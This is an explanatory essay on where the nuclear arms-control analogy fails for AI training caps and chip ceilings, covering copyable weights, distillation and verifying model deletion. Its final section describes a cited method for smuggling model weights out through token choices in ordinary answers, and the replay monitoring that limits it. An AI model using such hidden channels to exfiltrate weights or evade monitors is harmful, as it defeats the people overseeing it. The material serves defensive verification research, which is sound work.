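# Where the nuclear arms control comparison fails for AI compute limits: copyable weights, faint signatures and dual-use chips

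## Why are limits on AI training compared with nuclear test bans and arsenal ceilings?

Limits on AI training are proposed rules by which governments would cap how much computation anyone may use to build a new AI model, or how many of the specialised chips needed for it anyone may hold or connect together. No international limit like this exists. The United States and China agreed at their September 2026 summit, according to the American account, to a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes both as confidence-building measures, with no verification or enforcement.

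Advocates of firmer limits on AI usually borrow from nuclear arms control. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay that opposes the comparison, lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI among those who have pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 scholarly works that look to the nuclear domain for lessons. One reason is that nuclear arms control has a long record. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, against two major ones in all other arms control since the Second World War.

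### Training, weights and chips

The AI models at issue are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process many times. The whole computation is called a training run and usually lasts weeks or months. It produces a file of weights, which is the model. Inference is the use of the finished model, when chips run a user's question through the weights to produce an answer.

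Training and running AI models both consist mostly of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. One such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and total FLOP measure the size of a training run roughly as kilotons of TNT measure the size of an explosion. AI chips are processors that perform enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. Their computing power is usually measured against Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. One H100-equivalent is that peak speed rounded up to 10^15 FLOP per second.

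Real training never reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The size of a run therefore follows from four quantities:

**total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time**

At 40 percent of peak, a reasonable working figure, each H100-equivalent delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A thousand of them perform 4 × 10^17 per second and reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A hundred chips get to the same total in about nine and a half months, and ten thousand get there in three days. Chips and time trade off against each other in this arithmetic, so a limit on total FLOP restricts the product, while a limit on chips restricts one factor and only determines how long the product takes. (In practice very large clusters lose some efficiency, and very slow runs have their own problems, but the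 proportion is close enough for judging treaty limits.)

### Three nuclear precedents

Nuclear test bans restrict explosions. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground tests legal. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* (2026) recounts the bargaining behind that omission. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, Washington wanted seven, and seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. In 1974 Washington and Moscow agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The comprehensive ban of 1996 covers nuclear explosions of every size, but Baker judged that it was not on track to enter into force. These treaties made it harder for a state to try out a new design and learn whether it worked, but they did not remove any existing weapons.

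Arsenal ceilings restrict what a state already has. SALT I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, froze the number of launchers for strategic ballistic missiles. Each side checked the other with national technical means, the treaty term for satellites, sensors and other tools a state uses to monitor another without that state's help. START I, from 1991, limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, which required each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. Inspectors also made hundreds of site visits in the treaty's first few years.

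The last treaty in this line was New START, signed in 2010. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* gives its limits as 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles for each side. It expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By October, according to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, there were neither tacit understandings nor talks on a successor. Anyone who cites the US–Russian ceilings as a model for AI is therefore citing limits that have lapsed, at least for now.

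The remaining precedent is safeguards, the IAEA's system for confirming that nobody has diverted civilian nuclear material towards a bomb. Governments report what material they have and where it is. Inspectors then visit to measure it, check the layout of plants and install surveillance equipment. The system's known weakness is the undeclared facility, which a state had a duty to report but kept secret. Baker found that the older form of safeguards, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed such facilities.

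People writing about AI often conflate nuclear safeguards with arms control. *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), by the nuclear specialists Panda and James McKeon, separates verification inside a state from verification between states. Under safeguards, an international agency checks that a country's civilian programme is civilian, while under arms control the parties monitor each other and each judges whether the other is complying. The distinction matters for AI because a US–Chinese limit on training would be an agreement between rivals, but most of the hardware sits in commercial data centres, where checking would look much more like an IAEA inspection. That similarity doesn't mean an agency could have IAEA-style authority over the two leading powers, since the nuclear-weapon states never accepted that authority over their own arsenals.

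### Run caps and hardware ceilings

A run cap, which forbids or sets conditions on any single training run above a set number of FLOP, is the counterpart of a test ban. Both put a numerical limit on the size of an event, and both are meant to stop somebody from developing something new. A hardware ceiling, which limits the AI chips that a party may hold or connect together, is the counterpart of an arsenal ceiling because both limit a stock. Inspectors who miscount a stock can count it again later, but an event that nobody noticed at the time has to be reconstructed from whatever traces remain.

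A cap on AI training runs does not have to ban large ones. *Proving the Negative* uses as its reference case an agreement between Washington and Beijing that allows any run above a threshold if the developer declares it in advance and accepts monitoring. This gives the other country warning, which is less than restraint but might be easier to negotiate when both countries intend to keep building AI.

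The most fully drafted proposal with both instruments is much stricter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that regards AI far beyond human ability as a likely cause of human extinction. They imagine a coalition under an Executive Council that at first has only two members, the United States and China. Each can veto decisions of a technical body that keeps the registers, coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the limits. The draft rests on three FLOP thresholds:

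| Total FLOP | Rule in the draft | Time to reach it on 16 H100-equivalents at 40 percent of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 | Developers may train only after reporting the run and obtaining approval, and under monitoring | 18 days |
| Above 10^23 | No post-training | 6 months |
| Above 10^24 | No training runs at all, apart from specially authorised exceptions | 5 years |

Post-training means further training of a model after its main training run. The draft also counts any training of a model older than the agreement as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of those are freely available and no treaty could recall them, so the lower figure is meant to prevent large modifications to them.

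For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, the state must hand over all the training code, give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the training data, and supply an estimate of total FLOP. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing before it begins, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list. This is verification between states in Panda's sense, though it will often take place inside a private company's building. No nuclear test ban gave a rival's inspectors a say in whether a permitted test could go ahead.

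Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed this threshold by accident. Chips would count as one cluster if they share a location, are connected by fast links, or work together on one task. A separate limit on total memory would make it harder to spread a prohibited training run over many small groups of chips. States would have 120 days to locate and register their clusters, would update the register at least every 90 days, and would give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

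The cluster limit makes the run cap harder to break, as the last column of the table suggests. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips can pass the lowest threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the highest. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume each chip is about two and a half times faster than the standard assumption here. They assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and chips running at 50 percent of peak speed. On either estimate, the cluster limit lengthens the breakout time, the time from a decision to break the agreement until the prohibited product exists, for anyone working outside the declared sites. It does much less to delay a government that decides to use the chips inside those sites.

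Unlike START I, which capped the total that each side could deploy, the proposal by Scher and colleagues sets no maximum on the chips a country may own, provided they are in declared facilities and monitored. An October 2026 proposal, described in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, is closer to arms reduction. It would halt production of chips that can train new frontier models, phase out existing ones, and make chips that are practical only for inference on approved models. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a co-author of the proposal suggests a pause of maybe ten years.

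Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as precedent for setting a numerical limit on training, START I for declaring and concentrating assets, SALT I for not interfering with the other side's satellites, and the 1963 test ban for starting with what parties can verify. They note that precedent shows that a measure is feasible, not that it will work. They also call their numbers best guesses and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

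### The shared bottleneck

The comparison is attractive because both technologies need scarce physical inputs. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that a bomb requires enriched uranium or separated plutonium, just as an advanced model requires advanced chips. Few states have ever been able to enrich or reprocess nuclear fuel on an industrial scale. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China together account for more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the computing power needed for AI. Further up the supply chain, only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. According to the October proposal, each machine travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes. A treaty needs something that inspectors can find and count, and on this evidence chips qualify.

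Klyman and Piliero nonetheless think that the differences outweigh the similarities. They argue that AI lacks the clear line between peaceful and military work that nuclear technology has, since a system that helps chemists find drugs can also help someone make a nerve agent. They add that private firms lead the field (firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two) and that nobody can recall a model after its open release. They slightly overstate how separate peaceful and military nuclear work are. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and France reprocesses spent fuel for civilian reactors. The role of private firms is a real complication, but it has a precedent. Scher and colleagues note that Congress passed a law in 1998 to bring American companies into line with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

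Klyman and Piliero also accept that governments can control computing hardware. They prefer norms of behaviour to attempts to lock the technology down. Among other things, they suggest advance notice of large training runs, modelled on a US–Soviet agreement about dangerous manoeuvres at sea. That is close to the declaration rule in *Proving the Negative*, so even these critics of the nuclear analogy propose something near the mildest form of a run cap.

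Baker is more hopeful about verification. He argues that the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI hardware could shrink to a level that states have already managed in nuclear arms control. This would be demanding, because somebody must first develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and governments must build a limited checking system that they can expand later.

Four features of AI put pressure on the comparison:

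- A training run leaves behind a file of weights that its holder can copy, while a nuclear test leaves no usable bomb.
- Training has no distinctive long-range signature, meaning a physical trace, such as a seismic wave, by which an outsider can detect an activity.
- The chips that train a model can also run finished models for paying customers.
- Algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given quantity of training computation buys, keeps rising, so the same capability needs fewer FLOP each year.

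## What does a training run leave behind that a nuclear explosion does not?

A nuclear test destroys the device it tests. The state keeps its measurements and gains confidence that other bombs of the same design will work, but it still has to build them. A training run produces the finished product, a file of weights that the developer can use the same day and copy at almost no cost.

A bomb-maker can also skip the test, but nobody can skip training, because the weights don't exist until somebody has done the computation. The uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima was the first of its type to explode, and South Africa built six bombs without a confirmed test. Even a test ban that works perfectly may therefore leave a state with bombs, though it trusts them less than it would like, while an equally effective cap on training runs prevents any model above the cap from existing.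 More is therefore at stake when a cap on training runs fails.

### The size of a finished model

A model's file size is the number of weights times the storage each one takes, which is two bytes at 16-bit precision and half a byte at 4-bit precision. Developers can round weights to fewer bits, usually with little loss of quality. According to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*, Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and comes in three versions: 2.22 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits, 1.17 TB at 8 bits and 626 gigabytes (GB) at 4 bits. Ergo is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the weights and run them on their own hardware.

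*The Closing Window*, by Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, builds on the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues and puts the top open-weight models at around 1 TB. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, takes up about 893 GB. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, takes up 1.56 TB, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026).

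The time to copy such a file follows from one division:

**time = file size in bits ÷ speed of the link**

A link that carries 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data centre, moves one terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Kimi K3's weights would take 21 minutes. On a fast home connection of 1 gigabit per second, 1 TB takes a little over two hours. Real transfers are somewhat slower, but the training that produced the weights took weeks or months.

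*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relays the counterpoint that unauthorised copying of files this large may be somewhat easier to notice than the theft of smaller digital goods. If a company limits outgoing traffic from its most sensitive machines to 10 megabits per second, 1 TB takes more than nine days to transfer, which gives the company time to detect the copying. This helps protect a developer against thieves, but it does little for a foreign government worried about the developer itself or the state behind it, since they control the network links and can carry a drive out of the building.

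### Hardware to train and hardware to run

Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but that a cluster of only a few chips can then run it. DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why the gap is so wide. The model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token (a word or fragment of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, vLLM's guide to running the model with the open-source program vLLM.

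Training takes roughly six FLOP per active weight per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, produce the output, and about four more work out how to adjust the weight. The main training run therefore came to at least

**6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP,**

which is about nine times the highest threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Ten thousand H100-equivalents at 40 percent of peak would finish it in 27 days, and eight would need 93 years. Running the model takes only the two FLOP per active weight, so a thousand-token answer costs about 10^14 FLOP. Eight chips at the same working speed perform that many in about three hundredths of a second. (The answer takes longer in practice, mostly because the chips wait for data from memory.)

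The obstacle to running a single copy is therefore memory rather than speed. The chips must hold all the weights, because each token uses a different selection of them, and they also need room for the conversations in progress. The table compares Kimi K3's 1,561 GB with the memory of four kinds of eight-chip Nvidia server. The server counts come from SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide to another open-source program for running models.

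| Chips in the server | Memory per server | Servers for one copy of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 GB | 4 |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 2 |
| B200 | 1,536 GB | 2 |
| B300 | 2,304 GB | 1 |

One B200 server is only about 25 GB of memory short. DeepSeek V4 Pro is small enough for a single H200 server. The hardware can also be rented. Hyperstack, a chip rental company, describes running Kimi K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour the day after Moonshot published the weights. It says the model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. This is a vendor's account of its own service, but nothing in it is surprising.

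These numbers matter because the draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so two H200 servers count as exactly 16 H100-equivalents. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists that set-up as verified. The draft's separate memory limit could partly close this gap. A limit of 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s, would exclude Kimi K3 but still admit DeepSeek V4 Pro.

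Serving many users takes far more chips than running one copy, however. According to SGLang, a B300 server running Kimi K3 handles between 60 and 101 requests at once, depending on the settings. Amazon says that Ergo averages 14.3 minutes per task in one software engineering test. If each task took up one of the Kimi K3 server's request slots for 15 minutes, the server would complete between 5,800 and 9,700 tasks a day, and a million tasks a day would require roughly 800 to 1,400 chips. Handling a million requests at once would require 80,000 to 133,000 chips, about as many as Barnett's upper figure for training.

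Whether a single copy of a model is enough depends on the danger. A group that wants help with one cyberattack or one biological weapon needs only one copy, but a government that wants to automate its AI research needs many running in parallel, and chips limit how many it can run.

### Copyable bomb designs

Nuclear weapon designs can also be copied. Around 2001 Libya obtained drawings of a warhead from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, and analysts have traced the design to a bomb that China tested in 1966. Investigators later found digital files of a more compact design on computers belonging to members of the network. A state that has never tested a nuclear weapon can therefore benefit from another state's successful test decades later.

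Libya never came close to having a bomb. When it gave up its programme in 2003, it had drawings of a bomb but no material to put in a warhead. The IAEA's working figure for a first bomb is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Every further bomb needs a similar amount, however many copies of the drawings exist.

Chips limit what a state can do with a model's weights, somewhat as plutonium limits what it can do with bomb drawings. The weights are useless without hardware to run them, and a state with a hundred B300 servers can handle at most about 10,000 requests to Kimi K3 at once, however many copies of the file it has.

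Inference hardware is less like plutonium than it looks, though. A bomb uses up its plutonium when it explodes, while a server can run one task after another for years. The amount of hardware needed to start is also tiny by comparison and, unlike plutonium, it can be rented for $64 an hour. Suitable chips are already in ordinary data centres all over the world, whereas very few civilian users have a legitimate need for bomb-ready material. A shortage of inference hardware limits how much the holder of a model can do with it, but in most cases won't prevent them from using it altogether.

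### How one run multiplies

Theft is the most obvious way for weights to spread. The thief gets the entire result of the training, and the owner may not notice because the original weights are still there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an assessment that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build. Barnett adds that normal training also spreads copies, because developers load the weights on many chips at once and save intermediate versions. He also thinks a developer could smuggle out its own weights much more easily than an outsider could.

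Weights have leaked even when a company meant to keep some control over them. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone posted them on a public forum within about a week.

Most weights spread because companies publish them. Moonshot lets users download, modify and further train Kimi K3 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-weight Large 4 in October 2026, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. Ergo's licence restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue (ABC Money, 2026, *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model*). Amazon could sue a company that breached this restriction, but the licence doesn't technically prevent anyone from running the weights on their own servers.

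Mistral warned that the protections it runs on its own servers don't carry over to copies that users host themselves, as *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports. Open models also trail closed ones by only about four months on average, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

Whoever holds the weights can improve them with further training. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks after its preview version, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. Mistral used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed more, with its score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE rising from 12.8 to 62.7 between the preview and the official release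 of August 2026. The model's structure stayed the same, so further training is the likely reason.

This complicates the accounting under a cap on individual training runs. Three weeks on a thousand H100-equivalents amount to about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow a run of that size for a new model, subject to approval and monitoring, but it is seven times the draft's limit for post-training an existing model. Without that lower limit, a developer could start from a published model, benefit from all the computation that went into it, and keep every separate run under the cap.

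Distillation doesn't require the weights. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its Claude models on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers so the grades could guide reinforcement learning. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

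Anthropic based these attributions on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies' observations. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee. Both companies compete with those they accuse, and Anthropic also campaigns for the chip export controls that it says distillation undermines. Its claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on extraction therefore deserves some caution.

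If each exchange ran to 2,000 tokens, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro. That may be enough to teach a capable model new skills, especially with carefully chosen questions, but it is probably too little to replace the main training run. Anthropic says that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. But a distiller can start with an openly released base model, and the remaining training may then be small enough to escape notice.

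### Does copying make non-proliferation the wrong model?

The essay in AI Frontiers treats copying as part of a broader argument about excludability, or how far anyone can keep others from getting a resource. It describes the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel for nuclear materials. A cartel works only while its members control something that others can't get without them, such as plutonium or enriched uranium. Trained models don't meet that condition because they are software and because the companies that make them often profit from spreading them widely.

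This is a strong argument against trying to control models that are already public, since no inspector can recall Kimi K3. But proposals for a run cap try to control the hardware that makes the next model, and chips can't be sent over a network. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns in its subtitle that restricting access to models may undermine safety, yet it proposes a verification system, modelled on nuclear safeguards, to confirm how much computation went into training. Barnett's plan also restricts new training but permits inference on existing models, which he doesn't consider catastrophically dangerous.

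AI Frontiers addresses this reply, arguing that chips may not be excludable either. Smugglers have brought large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese firms may eventually learn to make what now comes from a handful of companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Better algorithms also reduce the need for chips. And if open models that lag slightly behind are good enough for most business and military purposes, states have less reason to stockpile the controlled chips.

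Smuggling is a weaker objection to compute limits than it seems. Khan's network sold centrifuges, and nobody concludes from this that centrifuge controls are pointless. The damage depends on how many chips get through compared with how many the forbidden activity needs. A thousand smuggled H100s are enough to run about thirty copies of Kimi K3, but a training run the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro's would take nine months on them. Leaks on that scale defeat any attempt to control who uses a model, though it takes much larger ones to defeat a limit on training new models.

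A Chinese chip industry would be a bigger problem for Western export controls than for an agreement that included China, since the agreement would cover Chinese factories too. The point about open models also supports a cap on new training runs, because governments give up less by agreeing to one if existing models really do satisfy most needs. Algorithmic progress is the strongest objection to the hardware reply, because it reduces the amount of hardware needed for the forbidden activity.

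### What one breach is worth

Because models can be copied, a single violation does more damage to a cap on training runs than to a ceiling on hardware. Secretly exceeding a chip ceiling by 10 percent gives a party only that much extra hardware, but a party that completes one forbidden training run has the forbidden model and can give the file to others. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of stopping each illegal run before it finishes, and ten developers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

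Governments can do little if they discover a training run only after it has ended. They can seize the chips, but the weights may already be elsewhere, and the developer would have great difficulty proving that it had deleted every copy. Barnett recommends that governments at least monitor the developer's inference from then on, but concedes that this may not be enough if copies were moved earlier. Full containment would mean monitoring every machine able to run the model, which for a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro means finding every suitable server with eight chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests keeping the weights of a sensitive model at a few secure sites from the start. Barnett concludes that preventing the training is far easier than containing the result, so inspectors have to notice a run before it ends.

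The value of an illegal model also depends on what other developers are doing. AI Frontiers argues that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the usefulness of an AI model varies with its performance. In today's open race, a model loses its lead quickly, as Mozilla's four-month lag implies, so a thief who steals one soon has to steal another. If everyone else obeys a cap, competitors can catch up only as far as better algorithms allow within the limit, and the violator's model could remain the strongest in the world for years.

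## Can a state prove that it has deleted a prohibited model?

If inspectors discover a prohibited training run after it has ended, the government responsible can delete all its copies of the model and still be unable to convince anyone that it has done so. Giving up missiles or bombs is easier to verify. States have destroyed missiles while the other side watched, and inspectors have compared the uranium a state handed over with the uranium it must have produced.

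### Watching missiles and counting uranium

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987. It gave each side three years to destroy its ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, according to the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles. By May 1991, the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

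The procedure works because a missile exists in only one place. Inspectors start with the declared number and watch each missile being destroyed until none are left. They still have to worry about undeclared missiles, and some missiles fell outside the treaty. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that West Germany and four Warsaw Pact states destroyed their own missiles between 1991 and 2002 without INF inspectors checking. But neither country could bring back the missiles it had destroyed, so when the treaty ended in 2019, each had to build new ones.

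South Africa is closer to the AI case, because it destroyed its bombs before any inspector arrived. In February 1990 its president ordered the dismantling of six finished bombs and the parts of a seventh. By 6 September 1991 technicians had melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect ten days later. The government admitted to the weapons programme only in March 1993, after it had destroyed most of the classified documents.

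Inspectors could nevertheless work out how much bomb material the country should have had. Enrichment moves uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, from one batch to another without creating any. A thousand kilograms of natural uranium contains about 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. If a plant uses this to make 5 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium, 4.5 kilograms of the isotope are in the product and about 2.6 kilograms should be in the depleted uranium left over. If the leftovers contain much less than that, somebody may have hidden some of the product.

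The first calculation for South Africa's pilot enrichment plant didn't balance. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) gives as a possible reason that the plant had kept careful accounts of its enriched uranium but had no proper measurement programme for the depleted uranium, which had little financial value. In 100 tonnes of depleted uranium, an error of 0.02 percentage points in the measured share of uranium-235 changes the total by 20 kilograms, nearly enough for a bomb.

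The inspectors therefore took samples and compared the declared production with operating logs, transfer records and electricity consumption. They were lucky that the plant had kept many records from the mid-1970s, since safeguards agreements require plants to keep them for only five years. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), further work on thousands of documents greatly reduced the discrepancy, and the team judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could not have produced more highly enriched uranium than South Africa had declared. A separate audit found that the weapons-grade uranium sent to the bomb-makers had come back.

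Some gaps remained in 1993. The balance at a second plant, which made low-enriched uranium for power stations, still showed a discrepancy. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, or how technicians had taken apart the first demonstration bomb. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, recalls the work as the IAEA's only nuclear weapons engineer at the time. He found South Africa's account of its weapons true as far as anyone could determine, and gives much of the credit to its cooperation. The IAEA drew its formal conclusion that all the country's nuclear material was accounted for and in peaceful use only in 2010. (Part of the delay was procedural. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that South Africa adopted the IAEA's stronger inspection protocol only in 2002.)

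Nuclear disarmament therefore doesn't offer certainty either, but it gives inspectors a quantity with a margin of error, which they can compare with the amount needed for a bomb.

### Why weights have no balance to reconcile

The 1993 IAEA report gives several tests for whether a weapon component counts as destroyed. One is that nobody could restore it faster or more cheaply than they could redesign or rebuild it. A deleted model passes this test only if no usable copy survives anywhere, because restoring the model from a copy only requires copying a file.

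Copies of a model accumulate long before it is finished. A developer that saves a checkpoint, or intermediate version, every six hours during a 27-day training run ends up with 108. At 1 terabyte each, they would fit on five large hard drives, and the last few would be almost as capable as the final model. Automatic backups and the machines that test the model or run it for users may hold more copies. Any of these machines could have sent a copy to a computer that inspectors don't know about.

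Inspectors might be able to reconstruct the training run itself, much as the IAEA used electricity records to reconstruct South Africa's production. If a data centre ran 10,000 chips for a month and its declared work accounts for only ten days, the operator would have to explain the other twenty. But these records only show how much computation took place. Copying a model uses none of the inputs to training, so the records would look the same whether the developer had one copy or a thousand.

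Inspectors can't rely on searching for copies either. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, identifies exact copies, but it changes completely if somebody rounds the weights or trains them a little further. An encrypted copy looks like random data, so inspectors can't tell it from any other encrypted file.

Barnett concludes that verifying deletion is an unsolved problem, even when a state really has deleted every copy. He therefore considers prevention easier than containment, because states that can't rule out a surviving copy have to plan as though one exists. For the same reason, he rates the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He considers it difficult to track down dispersed chips again, and possible to recover from tampering with chip monitors.

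The argument is persuasive about models that are catastrophically dangerous. It is weaker as a comparison of drawbacks, because governments don't know in advance which training runs will produce such a model. Barnett himself says that nobody can reliably predict a system's capabilities before training it. Prevention therefore also means giving up some models that would have been harmless, and the comparison should include the value of those models.

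### What partial remedies can prove

Inspectors can establish that a particular machine no longer holds the weights. One method is to fill all its memory and storage with random data, then ask for parts of that data back, or for a fingerprint of all of it combined with a fresh random number. Random data can't be compressed, so if the machine answers correctly from its own memory and storage, it has no room left for the model. A link carrying 10 gigabits per second fills the 640 gigabytes of chip memory in an eight-H100 server in under nine minutes, though the server's disks take longer. Inspectors must know how much storage the machine really has and make sure it can't fetch the answers from another computer. The test doesn't cover drives removed before the inspection.

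A second approach is to limit what can leave a data centre. The simplest way is to cap total traffic, but a company with millions of users has to send out a lot of data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an intruder who controls a company's inference servers and hides the weights inside ordinary answers. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and software then picks one using random numbers. Where two tokens are about equally likely, the intruder can use one to stand for 0 and the other for 1. The answer still reads normally, but an accomplice who asked the question can decode it.

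This defence works because a computer's random numbers usually come from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. The company logs each question, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server then reruns a random sample with the same model and checks whether it gets the same tokens. Sometimes it won't, because chips may add numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences sometimes change which of two nearly tied tokens is picked. The software flags tokens that such differences can't plausibly explain. An intruder who wants to stay hidden can therefore use only the small variation that normal servers also produce.

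In tests on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, this cut the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the original amount. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days, up from about one. (The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another, a big difference for anyone who has to investigate the alarms.)

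The remaining leak is about 5 gigabytes a day. At that rate, the 16-bit version of Amazon's Ergo would take 444 days to steal and the 4-bit version only 125, so a thief has good reason to compress the model first. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, a follow-up by Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), also concludes that monitoring can reduce the leak but can't stop it, because an inference server has to send answers.

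Rinberg and colleagues assume that the logs and the checking server are trustworthy, that the intruder can't predict which answers the server will check, and that nobody physically removes a drive. These assumptions are much harder to make under a treaty, because the suspected state owns the building. A rival government would want its own inspectors to guard the checking server and the exits, and they would have to be in place before the prohibited model was on site.

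Tamper-evident logs could help. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. If inspectors keep a recent hash, they can confirm that nobody has rewritten the history up to that point, but not that the machine logged everything it did. Barnett adds that someone might extract the weights through side channels (physical traces such as a chip's power consumption), and even a perfect log of the training would not record the extraction.

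The logs are still worth protecting after a breach. Kelley's first lesson from his inspections is not to destroy evidence before a thorough analysis. A government eager to show good faith could easily make this mistake by wiping its servers, which would erase both the weights and the records of where they had gone. Inspectors would do better to copy the logs and list every drive before supervising the wiping.

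Finally, inspectors can use the same replay method to check that chips run only approved models, because a different model given the same question and seed soon produces different tokens. Rinberg and colleagues cite related work that distinguished a model from its own 4-bit version almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output. But this only identifies the model behind the answers that inspectors checked, so a server with spare capacity could also run another model and keep its output out of the log. States that don't trust such checks could power the chips down and let inspectors confirm it, which Barnett treats as a last resort because it gives up all the economic value of the hardware.

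Every one of these methods needs a known machine. None of them can find a copy that is already somewhere else.

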